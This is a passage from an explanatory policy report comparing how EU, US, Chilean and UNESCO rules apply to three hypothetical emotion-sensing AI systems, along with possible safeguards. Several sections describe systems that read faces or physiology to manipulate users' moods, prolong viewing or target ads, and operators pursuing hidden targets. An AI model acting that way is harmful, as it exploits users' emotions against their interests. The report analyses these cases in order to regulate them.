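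Outside work and education, an organisation that uses emotion recognition has to tell people about it by the time their exposure begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a pop-up that tells players, before a computer game starts, that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The AI Act does not require the organisation to explain why it uses emotion recognition, although data protection law has its own rules on disclosing purposes. Giving notice does not make an otherwise illegal use legal.

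Notices may do little to reduce a system's influence, judging by the experiment in which Wei, Qu and colleagues revealed that a chatbot had access to heart rate and pupil size.

From December 2027, emotion recognition that is not banned will count as high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines put smartwatch software that detects feelings from heart rate in this category, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*.

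All three systems also generate content that needs machine-readable marks. For text, the European Commission includes rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning, which is all the advertising system does. Shoppers would not normally see these marks. A visible label is compulsory only for deepfakes and for some texts on matters of public interest. But the Commission's definition of a deepfake can include realistic people who do not exist, so many of the video app's generated clips might need a visible label.

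### Data protection and neural data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data therefore cover a face scan used to log in, but not necessarily the same camera image when software uses it only to estimate a mood. The patient's EEG is sensitive because it is health data, so the clinic needs her explicit consent or another specific ground, such as providing care. The video app might also be handling health data if its readings revealed depression. Click histories are usually ordinary personal data, though shoppers can object at any time to their use for direct marketing.

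These rules matter most for systems that the AI Act does not ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that such systems may still be unlawful under the GDPR. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR in a separate package. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreement had delayed a vote on that package.

At least four US states have extended their privacy laws to neural data since 2024. California's law covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a mood estimated from clicks. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. Colorado's definition applies only to data that someone uses or intends to use for identification, which an app that adjusts music may never do. Montana added neural data to its genetic privacy law. State privacy laws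 often exempt information that federal medical privacy law already protects, so these four laws matter more for consumer headsets than for clinics.

Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of the company's consumer EEG headsets. The dispute was over how Emotiv stored and used the recordings, so the ruling does not establish what a company may do to change someone's brain activity.

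UNESCO's member states went further in November 2025, when they adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It covers neural data and also other data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states. It advises against non-therapeutic neurotechnology for children and calls on governments to regulate products that influence behaviour or encourage addiction.

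### When music becomes a medical device

Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. In the EU, an app is a medical device if it is sold to treat anxiety, but usually not if it is sold for relaxation. EU rules put therapeutic devices, such as closed-loop systems, in the highest risk class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. It is debatable whether calming music counts as such a device, but a literal reading would put the clinic's app in the same class as automated defibrillators.

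In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Prism, a related system that uses EEG neurofeedback alongside other treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The agency generally does not enforce device requirements for low-risk wellness products that promise only relaxation, so a company can avoid having to prove that its music treats anxiety by not making that claim. The video app makes no medical claim, so it needs no clinical evidence, even if it affects its viewers' moods more than the clinic's app affects its patient's mood.

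### Addictive design

US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Families, school districts and states that have sued social media companies therefore concentrate on design features, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, that they say are addictive to young people. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The verdict doesn't decide the other cases, and the companies can appeal. The video app might be easier to sue than Meta or YouTube, because its records could show that it kept playing clips to a child whose face looked exhausted.

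A 2024 California law restricts the use of minors' data to personalise their feeds without a parent's consent. A federal appeals court declined to block most of the law in September 2025.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks created by their design, and to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke this law. The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026 that would cover addictive design, among other subjects. The proposal would have no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on it.

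| Rule | Clinic's music app | Advertising system | Face-reading video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Consented treatment that meets medical standards is outside it | Applies only in unusually harmful cases | Could apply if significant harm is likely |
| EU ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools | Applies if an employer or school uses it without a medical or safety reason | Does not apply | Applies if an employer or school uses it, but not at home |
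| EU notice of emotion recognition | Required | Not required | Required if it infers emotions |
| EU marking of generated content | Music | Text | Generated clips only |
| EU high-risk duties | Not yet | None for emotion recognition | Not yet, and older versions may be exempt |
| GDPR | Stricter rules for health data | Ordinary rules, with a right to object to marketing | Ordinary rules, unless it identifies people or reveals their health |
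| US state neural-data laws | May apply, with medical exemptions | Do not apply | Generally do not apply |
| Chile's protection of brain activity | Applies to EEG | Unlikely to apply | Untested for facial readings |
| UNESCO recommendation, not binding | Covers it | Mostly outside it | Covers data used to infer mental states |
| Medical device rules | Apply if it is meant to treat anxiety | Do not apply | Do not apply |
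| US lawsuits over addictive design | Unlikely | Unlikely | Plausible, especially for children |
| Digital Services Act | Does not apply | Rules on platform advertising may apply | Applies if it is an online platform, with more duties if very large |

### How systems could escape the rules

The video app's operator could switch off the camera and estimate mood from skips, pauses and the time of night. This might reduce accuracy only a little, since most feelings are hard to detect accurately with a camera. The operator would no longer have to give notice of emotion recognition or prepare for the high-risk duties, but the manipulation ban and ordinary data protection rules would still apply.

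A law could close this gap by covering any inference about a person's emotions, whatever data it came from. But it would also cover much harmless software, such as a program that moves angry emails to the front of a customer service queue. A law covering only systems that use such inferences to change someone's state would be narrower, but authorities would have to establish the system's purpose.

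Another gap arises when the harm to each person is slight. If the video app keeps 50 million people watching for four extra minutes a night, they lose a total of 3.3 million hours a night, but few of them could show significant harm. The European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but adds that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". On that reading, small individual losses don't count as significant harm, even when millions of people have them.

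Consumer law is more promising here. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices do not require significant harm, and the Commission's 2021 guidance on them classes continuing to scroll through a feed as a consumer decision that a company could unfairly influence. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. It is also unclear how a court would value four lost minutes.

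The EU's manipulation ban also covers unintended effects, so proving intent is less of an obstacle than proving cause. An authority has to show that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made, which requires some idea of how they would have behaved with a different feed. The operator could find out by randomly giving some viewers a feed driven by another person's facial readings, but it has little reason to run that experiment if it fears the result.

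The AI Office enforces parts of the European Union's AI Act. Under the 2026 amendments, it can order the companies it supervises to keep relevant data and provide access to their systems. The Office could use this to find a target such as "maximise watch time" and see how the system worked towards it. But old logs may not show what viewers would have done without the camera.

### Safeguards and what they would cost

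Letting viewers choose the target would stop an operator from secretly pursuing a different one, provided the system followed their choice. A viewer could ask for half an hour of comedy, for example, instead of being kept watching it for as long as possible. Choosing the target wouldn't protect someone who asks for something harmful, or make a poor proxy for the target more accurate. In exposure therapy, the target would have to allow for temporary fear. The closest evidence comes from a feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated preferences, but nobody used it in daily life, and it did not adjust to viewers' emotions.

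A limit on how far a system may move someone's state can be no more reliable than the sensor that measures that state. Suppose the limit is 10 points above the viewer's usual arousal, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. Even if the viewer's arousal had not changed, about 11% of readings would exceed the limit. Averaging ten independent readings would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but it would not correct errors that always go in the same direction. The baseline would also have to stay fixed. If it moved with the viewer's arousal, the system could raise that arousal by one point a night, or 30 points in a month, without reaching the limit.

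Limits on loudness or session length are easier to enforce because the system can measure both accurately. Therapy sometimes needs larger changes, so a clinician should be able to raise a limit with the patient's agreement. Carroll and colleagues used simulations to test a related idea, a penalty on changing users' tastes. There is no equivalent test for emotional states in people.

Keeping sensor data on the phone would prevent the operator from storing it, selling it or losing it in a data breach. It would not prevent manipulation, since the controller could run on the phone too. The operator might also infer the viewer's mood from the phone's requests, for example if it requests a soothing clip whenever he looks tense. Apple already withholds gaze data from apps on its Vision Pro headset, which shows that the approach is practical but not that it reduces influence. In therapy, the clinician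 would lose a way to spot problems unless the patient chose to share her readings.

A ban on using emotional readings for advertising would have a clear target. The European Commission already classes it as manipulation when a hidden system reads customers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Under a complete ban, authorities would not have to prove significant harm. The ban would barely affect therapy, except perhaps free apps that depend on advertising. But the video app could use faces to lengthen viewing and then fill the extra time with ordinary advertisements, so the ban would also have to cover readings that increase advertising revenue indirectly. An auditor could check compliance by showing happy and sad faces to otherwise identical accounts and comparing the advertisements. There is no direct evidence yet on how well such a ban would protect people.

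Logs open to independent audit would make the other safeguards easier to enforce. For each adjustment, a useful log would record the reading, the target, the content shown and the model version. For a patient, this would be a detailed medical record, so access would need strict limits. Simulations by Carroll and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues suggest that audits can understate harm, or miss it when it falls on a few users. Auditors should therefore examine heavy and vulnerable users separately, even if the average result looks fine.

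Rosenberg's proposals go further. He would bar augmented reality providers from keeping records of users' behaviour, limit the tracking and use of emotional data, and require providers to tell users when a system monitors their reactions. Virtual salespeople would have to look different from real ones and name their sponsor. They could not copy a user's face, voice or mannerisms, a technique he expects to make people more trusting.

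Deleting behavioural records would make long-term profiles harder to build, but would also make harmful systems harder to audit. Therapeutic apps also need some of these records, because EEG and facial readings are more useful when software can compare them with the same person's earlier ones. Short retention periods and records under the patient's control would reduce the conflict. The rules on appearance and sponsors would interfere with therapy much less than deletion would. Smith and colleagues' experiment gives some support for warnings that identify a chatbot's aim, but it did not test Rosenberg's markings or his rule against borrowed features.

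His most direct proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact on a user. This would stop the simulated couple in the coffeehouse from adjusting their sales talk to a listener's face. It could also stop a therapy program from finding the best way to persuade an anxious student that one bad exam won't ruin her life, so the ban would need an exception for treatment the patient has agreed to. The ban would probably miss the advertising system, because that system learns from pooled clicks over weeks instead of responding to one person in real time. The ban would cover the video feed only if keeping someone watching counts as persuasion.
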